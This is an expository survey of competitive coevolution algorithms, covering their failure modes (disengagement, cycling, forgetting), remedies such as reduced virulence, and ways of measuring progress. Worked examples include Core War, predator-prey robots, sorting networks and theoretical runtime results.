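"Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification" reports that 24 games per network worked well but does not compare this with other numbers of games or other mixtures of opponents. Its 33 runs compared networks that could grow with networks of fixed size, and the growing networks did better. Every run chose opponents in the same way, so the results cannot show how much that choice contributed.

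### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved small programs called warriors to play the 1984 game Core War, using only past champions as opponents. Warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions, copy itself elsewhere, or search for enemies before attacking. Any instruction can be read as data and changed, so a small edit to a warrior often has a large effect.

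The algorithm asks a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to write new warriors and modify existing ones instead of flipping random bits. The model receives a short manual for the game's programming language and an instruction to improve the warrior it is given. In early tests, larger models did not do significantly better.

In round 1, the program searches for a warrior that does well against a starting warrior. Each round's champion then joins the opponents and never changes again, and the next round searches for a warrior that does well against all of them. The program puts the candidate and all its opponents into the same battle, so adding an opponent makes the battle more crowded but does not add another match.

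A battle between N warriors distributes N units of fitness evenly over time, and the surviving warriors split each moment's portion equally. If four warriors fight and three of them crash halfway through, the survivor earns 0.5 in the first half and 2 in the second, while the others earn 0.5 each. A warrior therefore gains both by lasting longer and by eliminating others.

Within a round, the program keeps a varied set of warriors using MAP-Elites, which sorts them into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they touch, and stores only the best one in each cell. A new warrior competes only with the warrior in its own cell, so one design cannot take over the grid unless its variants behave very differently. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search did worse in each round, especially in later ones.

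Their first experiment shows why one opponent is not enough. They ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 percent, because each had adapted to the one opponent it trained against.

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran many rounds from 96 different human-written starting warriors and varied how many past champions each round used. They then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. The share of these that a champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds for every history length, even when each round used only the latest champion. One of the best champions beat 80 percent of them. A longer history mainly reduced cycles, which Kumar and colleagues counted as trios in which a beats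 b, b beats c and c beats a. A history of ten rounds produced 77 percent fewer cycles than a history of one.

The champions of different runs also came to behave more alike, judged by their results against the human warriors, while their code remained as varied. The trend was weak and appeared only across many runs. Within a run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues point out that some of this slowing comes from the method itself, because each new champion is a smaller part of a growing set of opponents. Nolfi and Floreano's objection to the hall of fame is also based on this shrinking share.

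Digital Red Queen evolves a single line of champions, with no second population. Each round uses past champions both as starting points for the search and as opponents. A champion can therefore face a copy of itself at the start of a round, which separate populations with separate halls of fame would prevent. GAME, an algorithm by Manai, Legendre and colleagues, applies a similar search to two sides. It fixes a set of solutions on one side, evolves a varied set of replies to them on the other, and then swaps the roles.

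## Ways a two-population run fails

The main failure that separate populations add is disengagement, in which one population wins every match and scores no longer differ within either population. In a single population playing a zero-sum game, one member's loss is another's win, so scores differ as long as some agents play better than others. Cycling, forgetting and over-specialisation also occur within one population, though in some games separation makes cycling harder to stop.

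### How populations disengage

Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) defines three simple number games for studying such failures. In the simplest, each genotype is a string of 100 bits, and the string with more 1s wins the match. Fitness depends only on match results.

Suppose population A has four strings with 60, 58, 55 and 51 1s, and population B has four with 72, 66, 64 and 59. A wins only one of the 16 matches, the one between its best string and B's worst, and only that win gives A's agents different scores. But the B string that lost has three wins while the others in B have four, so selection works against it. Under fitness-proportional selection it has a 41 percent chance of leaving no copies. If it disappears, every agent in A is likely to score zero and every agent in B to win all its matches, and then selection stops in both populations.

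In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) describes this as typical when one side has a built-in advantage. The members of the stronger side that still lose occasionally are the most useful opponents for the weaker side, but selection removes them first.

When two populations disengage, one population's average score stays at 0 and the other's at 1. Equal scores within a population are a less certain sign of disengagement if each agent plays only a few opponents, since those opponents may have been too strong or too weak to separate the agents. Cartlidge measures engagement by counting the different scores that occur. If C scores are possible and c of them occur, engagement in a population larger than C is (c − 1)/(C − 1). An agent that plays five opponents, with half a point for a draw, can have 11 different scores. If eight of them occur, engagement is 0.7.

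Mutation continues after selection has stopped. Suppose each bit in a 100-bit string has a 3 percent chance per generation of being replaced with a random bit. A population that averages 90 ones per string will average about 59 after 50 generations and 52 after 100. If this is the losing population, its scores are already zero, so a graph of them won't show the decline.

Disengagement can also happen when one population succeeds. Once every sorting network in a population sorts every list, they all get the same score on any test. As Cartlidge points out, the tests may then drift towards easy lists, and mutations can damage the networks without lowering their fitness.

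### Reduced virulence

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, took a remedy from biology. A cold spreads through contact between people, so the virus gains if its hosts stay well enough to go out. By analogy, they gave a parasite the highest fitness when its hosts won a quarter of the matches, and less if the hosts won none. Cartlidge's thesis gives a formula with an adjustable peak:

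f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the best score in its population, and λ is the value of x at which fitness is highest. The formula gives these fitness values:

| Score as a share of the best | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

In the example above, the B string with 59 1s has x = 0.75 and the other three have x = 1. With λ at 0.75, that string becomes the fittest of the four, and its chance of disappearing falls from 41 to 28 percent. With λ at 0.5, it is the only parent of the next generation. Cartlidge and Bullock selected parents by tournament, which uses only the order of the scores, so even the small lead at 0.75 has a large effect.

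Cartlidge and Bullock tested reduced virulence on the bit-counting game with 25 hosts and 25 parasites. Each host had one string of 100 bits. Each parasite had two, and a position counted if either string had a 1 there, so random strings gave a host 50 points on average and a parasite 75. Under ordinary scoring, where every win raised a parasite's fitness, both populations improved quickly and then disengaged. In the run they show, the disengagement lasted from about generation 75 to generation 450, and both populations fell back towards their random averages. Under reduced virulence the populations stayed engaged and both reached higher counts. When parasites had three strings each, the populations disengaged immediately and permanently under ordinary scoring but stayed engaged in every run with reduced virulence. Cartlidge and Bullock picked their graphs by hand but call them representative.

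Reduced virulence prevents disengagement but does not end it once it has begun. Cartlidge started some runs with hosts made entirely of 0s and parasites that had some 1s, and the time until a host first avoided defeat was the same for every λ. This is because parasites that all win every match all have x = 1, and therefore equal fitness, whatever the shape of the fitness curve.

Lower virulence also weakens selection. To measure this effect alone, Cartlidge used a single population whose members played one another and so could not disengage. After 600 generations the strings averaged 99.1 percent 1s with virulence λ at 1, 94.8 percent at 0.75 and 75.1 percent at 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that keeps the populations engaged. He also had the program adjust λ in each generation based on measured engagement. One version of this rule reached 99.2 percent in the single population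 and nearly eliminated disengagement with two populations.

Disengagement can cancel the whole benefit of evolving the opponents. In the two-population game, hosts that stayed engaged averaged around 90 ones, while disengaged hosts averaged about 50. Hosts that faced random strings in every generation did better than the disengaged hosts, averaging around 60, because a few of the random strings were always at the right level to separate better hosts from worse hosts.

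Cartlidge and Bullock then tested sorting networks with 13 inputs and 45 comparisons, the fewest known to be enough. Each parasite carried 40 lists, and each network faced one parasite. They ran each version 30 times and measured what share of all possible lists the best network could sort. With populations of 25, reduced virulence produced clearly better networks for the same computing time. The advantage shrank as the populations grew to 50 and then 100. This fits the explanation, since a larger population is more likely to contain an agent that can win. Cartlidge and Bullock call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyse.

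In Cartlidge's larger version of this test, ordinary coevolution did not do significantly better than random lists until the populations reached 100. When networks and parasites met and bred only with near neighbours on a grid, reduced virulence helped at every population size up to 225. Cartlidge suggests that neighbouring families of networks and lists meet repeatedly, so the lists can adapt to the flaws of particular networks. Adjusting λ automatically did no better here than using a fixed value.

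Other remedies follow the same principle. Rosin's "phantom parasite" slightly lowers the score of any parasite that beats every host. In Cartlidge's bit-counting runs, it did better than ordinary scoring, but worse than a λ of 0.75 or 0.5 when the parasites had a large advantage. Pagie and Mitchell gave extra credit to easier test strings, using a formula that suits only their majority task. A string that defeats a rule gets a score equal to the distance between its share of 1s and one-half, so a string with 50 1s out of 149 gets 0.16 and one with 74 gets 0.003.

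### Comparing agents against a shared opponent

A designer can keep selection working even when one population loses every match. Miconi and Channon do this without generations in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. Their program repeatedly picks two agents at random, plays them against each other and counts the loser's defeats. It replaces any agent that has lost N times with a new one.

One algorithm's first two-population version simply paired an agent from population A with one from population B, and this consistently led to severe disengagement. Once every agent in B could beat every agent in A, all of A's agents lost equally often, so the program was in effect removing them at random.

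In the corrected version, two agents from A each play the same agent from B. The one with the better score gets the win and the other gets the defeat, even if both lost their matches. For example, in Sims's contest for the cube, which Miconi and Channon also used, suppose the B creature finishes one unit from the cube both times, while the two A creatures finish three and four units away. Under Sims's formula the A creatures score 0.5 and 0.4, so the first gets the win and the second gets the defeat.

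The method takes no more matches than the first version because each comparison needs only one new match. The second A creature has already played this B creature, so the program picks another B creature, has it play the same A creature, and compares the two results.

Miconi and Channon report that comparing members of one population by their graded scores against the same opponent eliminated disengagement, though they give no figures. This works only if matches produce graded scores, because in a game with only wins and losses, two agents that both lose to the same opponent are still tied. Sims's method did not disengage in their experiments either, since it makes the same kind of comparison. The basic loop already gives all of A's agents the same opponents, so a designer who uses it would only have to replace wins with margins. However, margins may favour agents that reliably lose by a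 little over agents with a risky strategy that could sometimes win.

Miconi and Channon compared their algorithm with Sims's in 12 runs each, with two populations of 100 creatures. Their early version won by a wide margin. When they changed their copy of Sims's method so that 20 percent of creatures survived each generation instead of 50, it moved well ahead. A revised version of their own algorithm caught up only late in runs of 150,000 matches. These results do not measure the benefit of comparing agents against a shared opponent, because both algorithms do so.

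### Cycling

Matching pennies shows how two populations can chase each other. Each player chooses heads or tails. A's agent wins if the choices match, and B's agent wins if they differ. Suppose every genotype always makes the same choice, and 60 percent of A and half of B start with heads. Under fitness-proportional selection in large populations, the shares change as follows:

| Generation | Heads in A | Heads in B |
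|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 96% |
| 7 | 96% | 96% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 50% |

A moves towards whatever B is playing, and B moves away from A. After eight generations B is back at 50 percent heads, but A has gone from 60 to 99.8 percent heads. In a population of 50, that leaves an average of 0.08 agents playing tails. If none is left, B's heads players lose every match and vanish in the next generation. Every agent in A then loses to every agent in B, and the cycle ends in disengagement, which lasts until mutation brings back a tails player in A.

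Populations can also cycle when a genotype can mix its moves. Cartlidge bred two populations of 20 agents, A and B, to play rock-paper-scissors, with genotypes that gave the probability of each move. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has no weakness to exploit. But when the opponents mostly play paper, an agent that mostly plays scissors scores higher than the balanced one, so selection moves away from balance. In the run he describes, B's best agent always played paper at generation 120. Within five generations, A's best agent mostly played scissors. B then moved to rock, A to paper and B to scissors, and at about generation 165 B's best agent was playing paper again.

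A log of the champions' strategies reliably reveals such a cycle if the strategies are as easy to read as these. In other games, the usual check is to play champions from different generations against one another. Graphs of average fitness do not reveal the cycle reliably.

A single population can also cycle, as in the small game of Nim, but separation removes some stable mixtures that one population would reach. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 2 points and a loss scores −1. Under the replicator equation, a single population settles at equal shares of the three moves. Two populations cannot settle there, by the area argument from the hawk-dove analysis.

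Local interaction can break a cycle between the two populations. Pagie and Mitchell describe a common cycle on the majority task, in which test strings alternate between mostly 0s and mostly 1s while rules alternate between always answering 0 and always answering 1. In earlier work by Pagie and Hogeweg, this cycle could persist when the program kept shuffling individuals around a grid. Without shuffling, different types survived in different places, and good rules evolved.

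Cartlidge tested two other remedies, fitness sharing and reduced virulence, in a coin-tossing game that he designed for the purpose. He bred 50 hosts and 50 parasites, each with a string of 100 letters, H or T. The parasite tosses a coin that is more likely to land heads the more Hs its string has, with a probability of 50 percent for 50 Hs and 88 percent for 57. If the coin lands heads, the host wins if it has an H in at least 30 of the places where the parasite has one. If it lands tails, the same rule applies to Ts. A host with only Hs does well on heads and always loses on tails. These are the results of typical runs:

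| | Ordinary virulence | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without fitness sharing | Hosts switch back and forth between mostly H and mostly T | Hosts can win on both heads and tails |
| With fitness sharing | Hosts split into an H group and a T group | Hosts split at first, then learn to win on both |

Sharing stopped the cycle but led to a mediocre stable state, in which each host won about half its matches and still could not win on half the tosses. Reduced virulence worked better here because parasites could lose sometimes without being selected against. This gave an advantage to hosts that could beat some parasites on either toss. The evidence comes from one artificial game, and λ = 0.5 held back progress most in the single-population test.

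### Forgetting and over-specialisation

Abilities that no current opponent tests do not affect fitness, so mutation gradually destroys them. Suppose each agent has two numbers, and the winner of a match is the agent that is higher on whichever number differs more. If the first numbers range from 40 to 80 and the second from 48 to 52, the first number decides nearly every match. Small improvements in the second number then make almost no difference, and it can drift downwards without any sign of this in the scores, even though an agent from outside the run with 60 and 90 would beat everyone in it.

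Watson and Pollack used their number games to show that coevolution can oscillate and fail just because strategies have several dimensions, even if no strategies beat one another in a circle.

If the rules are changed slightly so that the number that differs less decides the match, wins can form a cycle. An agent with (1, 5) beats one with (3, 4) because their second numbers are closer and 5 is higher than 4. An agent with (2, 1) beats (1, 5) on the first number, and (3, 4) beats (2, 1), also on the first number. A population that moves from (3, 4) to (1, 5) to (2, 1) beats its predecessor at every step but ends up worse on both numbers than when it started. This can happen whether or not the opponents breed in the same population, so separation does not prevent it.

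Miconi and Channon's early runs used Sims's method, which scores every creature against the other population's latest champion. Both populations would evolve creatures that could reach the cube. Then one would produce a simple creature that exploited a particular weakness of the opposing champion. For example, some champions moved properly only if their sensors detected the opponent in the expected place, so an opponent could beat them by staying still or falling over. The simple creature became champion, and both populations more or less had to start again.

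To reduce the problem, Miconi and Channon removed some of the sensors and made selection harsher, but creatures that won by luck still occasionally became champions. Their own algorithm, which uses many different opponents, progressed more slowly but produced no completely helpless champions.

A hall of fame is the standard remedy for forgetting, but tests of it have had mixed results. Miconi and Channon cite experiments by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors. But in the more complex settings, robots from plain coevolution beat the hall-of-fame robots more often than they lost to them.

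### Tests that adapt to weak rules

Opponents that exploit weaknesses can also speed up the search. Pagie and Mitchell's evolved test strings did this by exposing the flaws of crude majority rules. To find out how much of the gain came from the patterns in the strings, Pagie and Mitchell also ran a version that evolved only the number of 1s in each string and arranged them at random in every generation. Good rules appeared in 23 of 100 runs of this version, compared with 86 when the patterns evolved too and two when the strings were random. Adjusting only the difficulty of the tests therefore helped somewhat, but most of the gain depended on the patterns.

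Pagie and Mitchell tested the best rule from each successful run on 10,000 random strings. Rules that had evolved against patterned tests did worse, classifying 76 percent correctly on average, compared with 80 percent for rules from the third version. These averages cover 86 and 23 runs respectively, so some of the gap may reflect which runs succeeded.

Other measurements support the idea that the rules had adapted to unusual tests. In one run, Pagie and Mitchell compared the rules' accuracy on the evolved strings with their accuracy on random strings that had the same numbers of 1s. Accuracy was lower on the evolved strings once the crude rules had appeared, and it stayed lower after good rules replaced them. They also tested five good rules from the last generation on strings from earlier in the run. These rules did better than the random baseline on strings that had evolved against the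 crude rules, but much worse on strings that had evolved against good rules, because those strings had adapted to weaknesses in the good rules.

The type of test also affected whether one rule took over the population. In a run with random strings, the first above-average rule spread through the whole population at around generation 100, and diversity never recovered. In a run with evolved strings, weaker types of rule survived alongside the best ones or kept reappearing. The version that evolved only the number of 1s fell in between. Pagie and Mitchell could not tell whether the extra diversity helped the search or was only a side effect.

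## Measuring progress and deciding when to stop

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a rising fitness graph means that the agents are getting better. In coevolution it can also mean that their opponents are getting worse. Suppose that an agent's chance of winning equals its own strength divided by the sum of the two players' strengths. Population A's win rate could then change in any of these ways:

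| | Strength of A | Strength of B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both become ten times stronger | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A doubles its strength | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| B loses half its strength | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Both get worse, B more so | 6 | 3 | 67% |

A's win rate against B can stay flat while both populations improve a lot, and it can rise either because A improves or because B declines. Average payoffs can also stay steady while the populations change. In DefendIt, the attacker-defender game of Lehre and colleagues, average payoffs had settled by generation 650, but the payoffs of individual agents on both sides became less varied over the next nine generations.

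*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) uses Thomas Miconi's distinction between local, historical, and global progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, and historical progress means doing better against opponents from earlier generations. Global progress means doing better against all possible opponents, which is a rise in expected utility. Designers cannot test an agent against every possible opponent, so they use samples, starting with opponents they already have.

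### Current champions against their ancestors

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the simplest test in 1995. The program saves the champions of both populations, A and B, at regular intervals. After the run, every champion of A plays B's champions from its own generation and all earlier ones, and B's champions do the same against A's. If A has made steady progress, its latest champion beats the oldest opponents easily and does worst against the most recent ones.

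Cycling produces a different pattern. In the matching-pennies example, almost all of A plays heads by generation 8. This is how A's agents from that generation would score, on average, against B's agents from each generation so far:

| Generation of B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 50% | 40% | 31% | 31% | 50% | 84% | 96% | 96% | 50% |

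A would beat the opponents it has just adapted to but lose to those from five or six generations ago. Its 50 percent score against current opponents does not reveal this.

### Tournaments across generations

If the program saves 50 champions per side, playing every A champion against every B champion fills a table of 2,500 pairings. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano called such a table a master tournament. Each row holds one A champion's results, and each column holds the results against one B champion. The opponent is the same throughout a column, so if scores rise from earlier A champions to later ones, A must have improved.

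The table also contains A's results against B champions from later generations. A's agents never met these champions in training, so the results give some indication of global progress, but the evidence is limited because the later champions descend from opponents that A did meet.

Stanley and Miikkulainen decided against playing every generation champion against every other in their robot duel because it would have taken too long. A run of 500 generations has 500 champions, which make 124,750 pairs. Each comparison took 288 games, with 144 arrangements of food played from each side, so comparing every pair would have needed about 36 million games. They also point out that counting wins can mislead, because a strategy that beats 499 of the 500 champions ranks above one that beats 498, even if the second strategy beats the first.

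### The dominance tournament

The dominance tournament builds a list of strategies in which each one beats all those before it. In every generation, the champions of the two populations play each other, and the winner becomes the generation champion. The first generation's champion starts the list. Each later champion plays the strategies already on the list until it loses, and joins the list only if it beats them all.

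If a run cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the list never has more than two entries. Paper joins because it beats rock, but scissors can't join because it loses to rock. The method also needs fewer comparisons than the full table. A run that ends with 15 entries needs at most 8,000, including the 500 that pick the generation champions.

The 13 runs in which networks could grow ended with lists of 11 to 19 entries, with an average of 15. When two strategies from a list played 288 games against each other, the one further along the list won about 50 more games than its opponent if they were one place apart, and about 150 more if they were ten places apart.

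Stanley and Miikkulainen also used the lists to compare algorithms, by measuring how far along the other runs' lists the last entry from each run could win. The average was 91 percent of the way for growing networks, 80 percent for networks with a fixed size of five hidden nodes, and 40 percent for those with ten. All the lists came from runs with growing networks, so this measure may favour that design. Still, no network with ten hidden nodes could beat the last entry on any of the 13 lists.

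The strict rule can also hide progress, because a champion that beats 14 entries by wide margins but narrowly loses to the fifteenth does not join the list.

### Opponents from outside the run

All the champions of one run share a history, so both populations may have the same weaknesses. A fixed panel of outside opponents avoids this problem. The hill-climber was tested this way against the backgammon program Pubeval, and Digital Red Queen against human-written Core War programs. If no such opponents exist, a designer can freeze part of the starting population and use it as the panel.

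Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, did this with a single population of 12 prompts. Each prompt contained instructions for the same language model on how to negotiate over three items, and an agent's score was the share of its total possible value that it obtained. In each generation, the program scored every prompt against five others from the population, added two new prompts made by merging, and removed two, with low scorers most likely to be removed. Six of the original prompts formed the panel, which had no influence on selection.

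A rising panel score does not prove that merging produced anything better. If the program only deleted weak prompts and copied the strongest, the average would rise until it equalled the score of the best original prompt. Chong and colleagues therefore counted a run as successful only if its final average beat that score, which was 0.771. They ran 40 generations three times for each of three ways of merging:

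| How the program made a new prompt | Average panel score at the start | At the end | Runs that ended above 0.771 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rewrote the whole prompt after seeing a rival's replies | 0.66 | 0.738 | 0 of 3 |
| The program added short rules that the model drew from a rival's replies | 0.65 | 0.850 | 3 of 3 |
| The program added lines copied from a rival's replies | 0.65 | 0.835 | 3 of 3 |

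Without the 0.771 standard, all three methods would have seemed to work.

The standard of 0.771 comes from pooling nine runs, which gave each original prompt 54 panel matches. In a single run, each prompt played only six, and the best score among the 12 ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 across the runs, even though the prompts were the same each time.

The panel was also limited because it contained only starting prompts, so a high score shows only that an agent beats those prompts. A good panel score can also coincide with a takeover. In each run that added rules or lines, between five and ten of the 12 agents were copies of another agent by generation 40.

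Champions from independent runs make a harder panel. Lehre and colleagues could not measure how far their DefendIt agents were from perfect play, because finding the best reply to even one fixed opponent is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. Instead, they ran two algorithms separately and saved champions from both every 10,000 games. They scored each population by its best agent, judging each agent by its worst result against the panel of all champions saved so far. The panel grows during the run, so a population's score can fall without its agents getting worse. The two algorithms can still be compared fairly at the same point in their runs, since both face the same panel.

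### Robots over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, used several of these tests on simulated predator and prey robots. Each side had a population of 80. A predator's fitness was the fraction of the time limit left when it touched the prey, and the prey's fitness was one minus the predator's.

Their algorithm, called Generalist, holds back some opponents to check for over-specialisation. In each phase, ten agents evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents, chosen to be strong and to differ in which agents can beat them. The algorithm then ranks the ten evolved agents and the 80 original ones by their results against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. An agent that improved only against its ten training opponents is therefore likely to be removed. Simione and Nolfi compared Generalist with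 a simplified version, which picked the ten opponents with the highest average fitness, and a plain version, in which every agent played all 80 opponents and none were held back. They ran each version five times for 150,000 generations.

Both populations improved, although the predators would have appeared to be getting worse on the fitness graph because their average fitness drifted down. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored 0.75 against predators of their own time and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000.

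To measure how long progress lasted, Simione and Nolfi looked for statistically significant differences between generations 10,000 apart. For historical progress, they compared each generation's results against older and current opponents. For global progress, they tested successive generations against the opponents of generation 150,000. The table gives the last generation at which they found further progress:

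| Version | Historical, predators | Historical, prey | Global, predators | Global, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Plain | none | none | none | none |

With only five runs per version, the exact generations are uncertain, and small differences between the first two rows mean little. The gap between these versions and the plain one is much clearer. Keeping some opponents back as a check produced lasting progress, while playing all 80 did not.

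A test across versions supports this. The Generalist robots, both as predators and as prey, scored higher against the final opponents from the other two versions than against their own, so the other versions had produced weaker opponents. The difference was largest for the plain version.

### Four algorithms with equal computing time

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared a later form of Generalist with three algorithms that store past champions, again on predators and prey. They ran each algorithm ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run. All four algorithms tested 40 slightly altered copies of a parent network against ten opponents, then shifted the parent's weights in the direction associated with better results.

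The Archive algorithm drew its opponents at random from a hall of fame. Maxsolve* limited the hall of fame to 25,000 champions and removed those that another champion matched or outdid against opponents from every period. Archive* had ten separate lineages on each side, which contributed to a shared hall of fame. Generalist kept 80 parents on each side and had no hall of fame.

At the end, all 40 predator champions played all 40 prey champions:

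| Algorithm | Parents per side | Predators' average fitness | Prey's average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 1 | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 10 | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 80 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist did significantly better than the others on both sides. In a master tournament with ten evenly spaced checkpoints after the start, it was also the only algorithm whose robots improved at every checkpoint. The other three made progress overall but sometimes got worse for a while.

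The ranking follows the number of parents, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of holding back opponents from the effect of keeping more varied agents. The 2019 study helps separate the two, because its plain version also had 80 agents per side and made no lasting progress. Nolfi helped develop Generalist, and both studies used the same kind of task, so tests by other researchers on other games would be useful.

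Even the best robots had weaknesses. One Generalist predator that usually did well spun on the spot when it met a prey that moved back and forth.

### Choosing when to stop and what to keep

A designer can run these tests at intervals and stop when champions no longer improve against an outside panel of opponents. A short pause is not enough evidence that progress has ended. In the robot duel, new dominant strategies became rarer after generation 200, partly because each had to beat a longer list of earlier ones, but they kept appearing until the runs ended at generation 500.

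The last champion may not be the best. The backgammon hill-climber, for example, at first got worse after an early peak. It is safer to save champions throughout the run and keep the one with the best panel score. That score tends to be too high, because the best of many noisy results usually includes some luck. A fresh set of matches gives a fairer estimate.

Stopping late does no harm if an algorithm reliably keeps a solution once it has found it. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies this for strict Nash equilibria, in which either side would lose by changing alone. In hawk-dove, an A population of hawks and a B population of doves form a strict equilibrium, while matching pennies has no strict equilibrium.

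### How much mutation an equilibrium can survive

Selection copies the equilibrium strategies, and mutation damages some of the copies. Benford and Lehre call an algorithm stable if selection makes up for the damage. More exactly, consider all possible pairs with one agent from each population, and the fraction of them that are equilibrium pairs. The algorithm is γ-stable if the chance of this fraction dropping to γ or below is exponentially small in the population size, even over an exponentially long time.

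Take Lehre's algorithm, which compares two random pairs and copies the winning pair. Suppose that three-quarters of each population plays its equilibrium strategy, so γ is 9/16. The copied A agent is certain to play the equilibrium strategy in two cases:

- Both A agents drawn play it. The chance of this is 56.3 percent.
- Only one of them plays it, but the B agent in the first pair plays the equilibrium reply. Any other A strategy does strictly worse against that reply, so the comparison goes the right way. The chance of this is 28.1 percent.

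So at least 84.4 percent of the copied A agents play the equilibrium strategy, and the same holds for B. Equilibrium pairs then make up at least 0.844², or 71.2 percent, of all pairs. Let q be the chance that mutation leaves both members of a copied pair unchanged. To keep the share above 9/16, 0.712 × q must be more than 0.5625, so q must be more than 0.79. The general condition for this algorithm, when the game has a single equilibrium pair, is

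q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)²

With bit-flip mutation, a q of 0.79 means an average of about 0.12 flips per genotype, so roughly one agent in nine changes.

Below 0.79, the result depends on the game. Below about 0.70, the algorithm cannot hold this share in any game with a single solution pair, provided the genotypes are long enough. If q is less than 0.25, equilibrium pairs soon almost vanish. This threshold matches the critical mutation rate that Lehre found earlier, about 0.69 flips per genotype, at which both members of a pair stay unchanged a quarter of the time.

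An algorithm with stronger selection can tolerate more mutation. If the program picks each parent as the best of ten candidates, judged by their worst result against ten opponents, the threshold for the same share of pairs in zero-sum games falls from 0.79 to 0.56. This requires 200 games for every pair of parents, compared with two or three for Lehre's method.

Benford and Lehre checked the theory on three zero-sum games with known equilibria, which they adjusted where necessary to make the equilibrium strict and unique. They used populations of 10,000, planted the equilibrium in a share of the pairs, and varied that share and q. They ran each combination 25 times, with 400,000 games per run. In all three games, the boundary between runs that kept the share and runs that lost it lay between the two theoretical limits, but its position differed from game to game. If each selection takes two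 or three games, a run covers only 13 to 20 generations of Lehre's algorithm, which is enough to see a rapid loss but not a slow one.

When a quarter of the pairs are equilibrium pairs, the formula gives a threshold of 1, which no mutation rate above zero can meet. The formula therefore does not guarantee that an equilibrium will spread after one pair first finds it, although this happened in some of the test games. The theory also leaves out recombination, halls of fame and the copying of champions unchanged, so the thresholds do not apply exactly to the basic loop described earlier.

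### Proofs about how long the search takes

Runtime analysis gives proven bounds on how many matches an algorithm needs to first find a solution, and on how that number changes as the problem grows.

Lehre's proof for two populations covers a game called Bilinear. Each agent is a string of n bits, and the payoff depends only on how many 1s each string has. A and B each have a target number of 1s, and when both strings are at their targets, neither side can gain by changing alone. A gains by dropping 1s when B's strings are below their target. B gains by dropping 1s when A is above its target and by adding them when A is below it.

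Lehre proved that his algorithm very probably gets close to both targets in a number of matches that grows only polynomially with n. In the proof, both populations first lose 1s until enough of A's agents have fallen below A's target, and then B's strings gain 1s until they come close to B's target.

The proof holds only under narrow conditions. B's target must be more than four-fifths 1s, and A's must contain almost none. The mutation rate must be below about 0.012 flips per genotype, and each population needs at least 2,000 × ln(n) agents, which is 9,210 for strings of 100 bits. At that length, the guaranteed upper limit on running time is more than 10¹⁵ matches, so the proof is useful for understanding how the time grows but not for predicting it. Lehre attributes the narrow conditions to the method of proof. In his trials, the algorithm found the exact solution for every pair of targets.

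By 2024, researchers had proved such results for competitive coevolution on only three kinds of problem: Bilinear, an artificial problem called Diagonal, and a class of symmetric zero-sum games. That year, Benford and Lehre extended the theory to impartial games, which are turn-based games without chance in which both players always have the same moves available. Their one-population algorithm stores move probabilities. With high probability, it finds a perfect strategy for any such game within n^O(s) matches, where n is the number of positions and s is calculated from the game's structure. For many games, s stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of n. They applied the result to Nim, Chomp and two coin games.

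An ordinary calculation that works backwards from the final positions solves the same games in time proportional to n. The proof therefore does not offer a faster way to play them, and n can grow exponentially with the size of the board. The proof does not cover chess, because each player can move only their own pieces.

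## Cooperation and coordination between separate populations

In zero-sum games, matches between copies of the same strategy provide no useful information for selection, so a designer can safely exclude them. When both players can gain from a match, excluding them can do harm, because a new cooperative strategy may have no good partners except its own copies.

### How tit for tat gets started

Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each match continue after every round with probability 0.9. A match then lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points a round, and two constant defectors earn 1. When the two types meet, tit for tat gets nothing in the first round, the defector gets 5, and both earn 1 in each of the nine further rounds they can expect. The total payoffs to the agent named on the left are:

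| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

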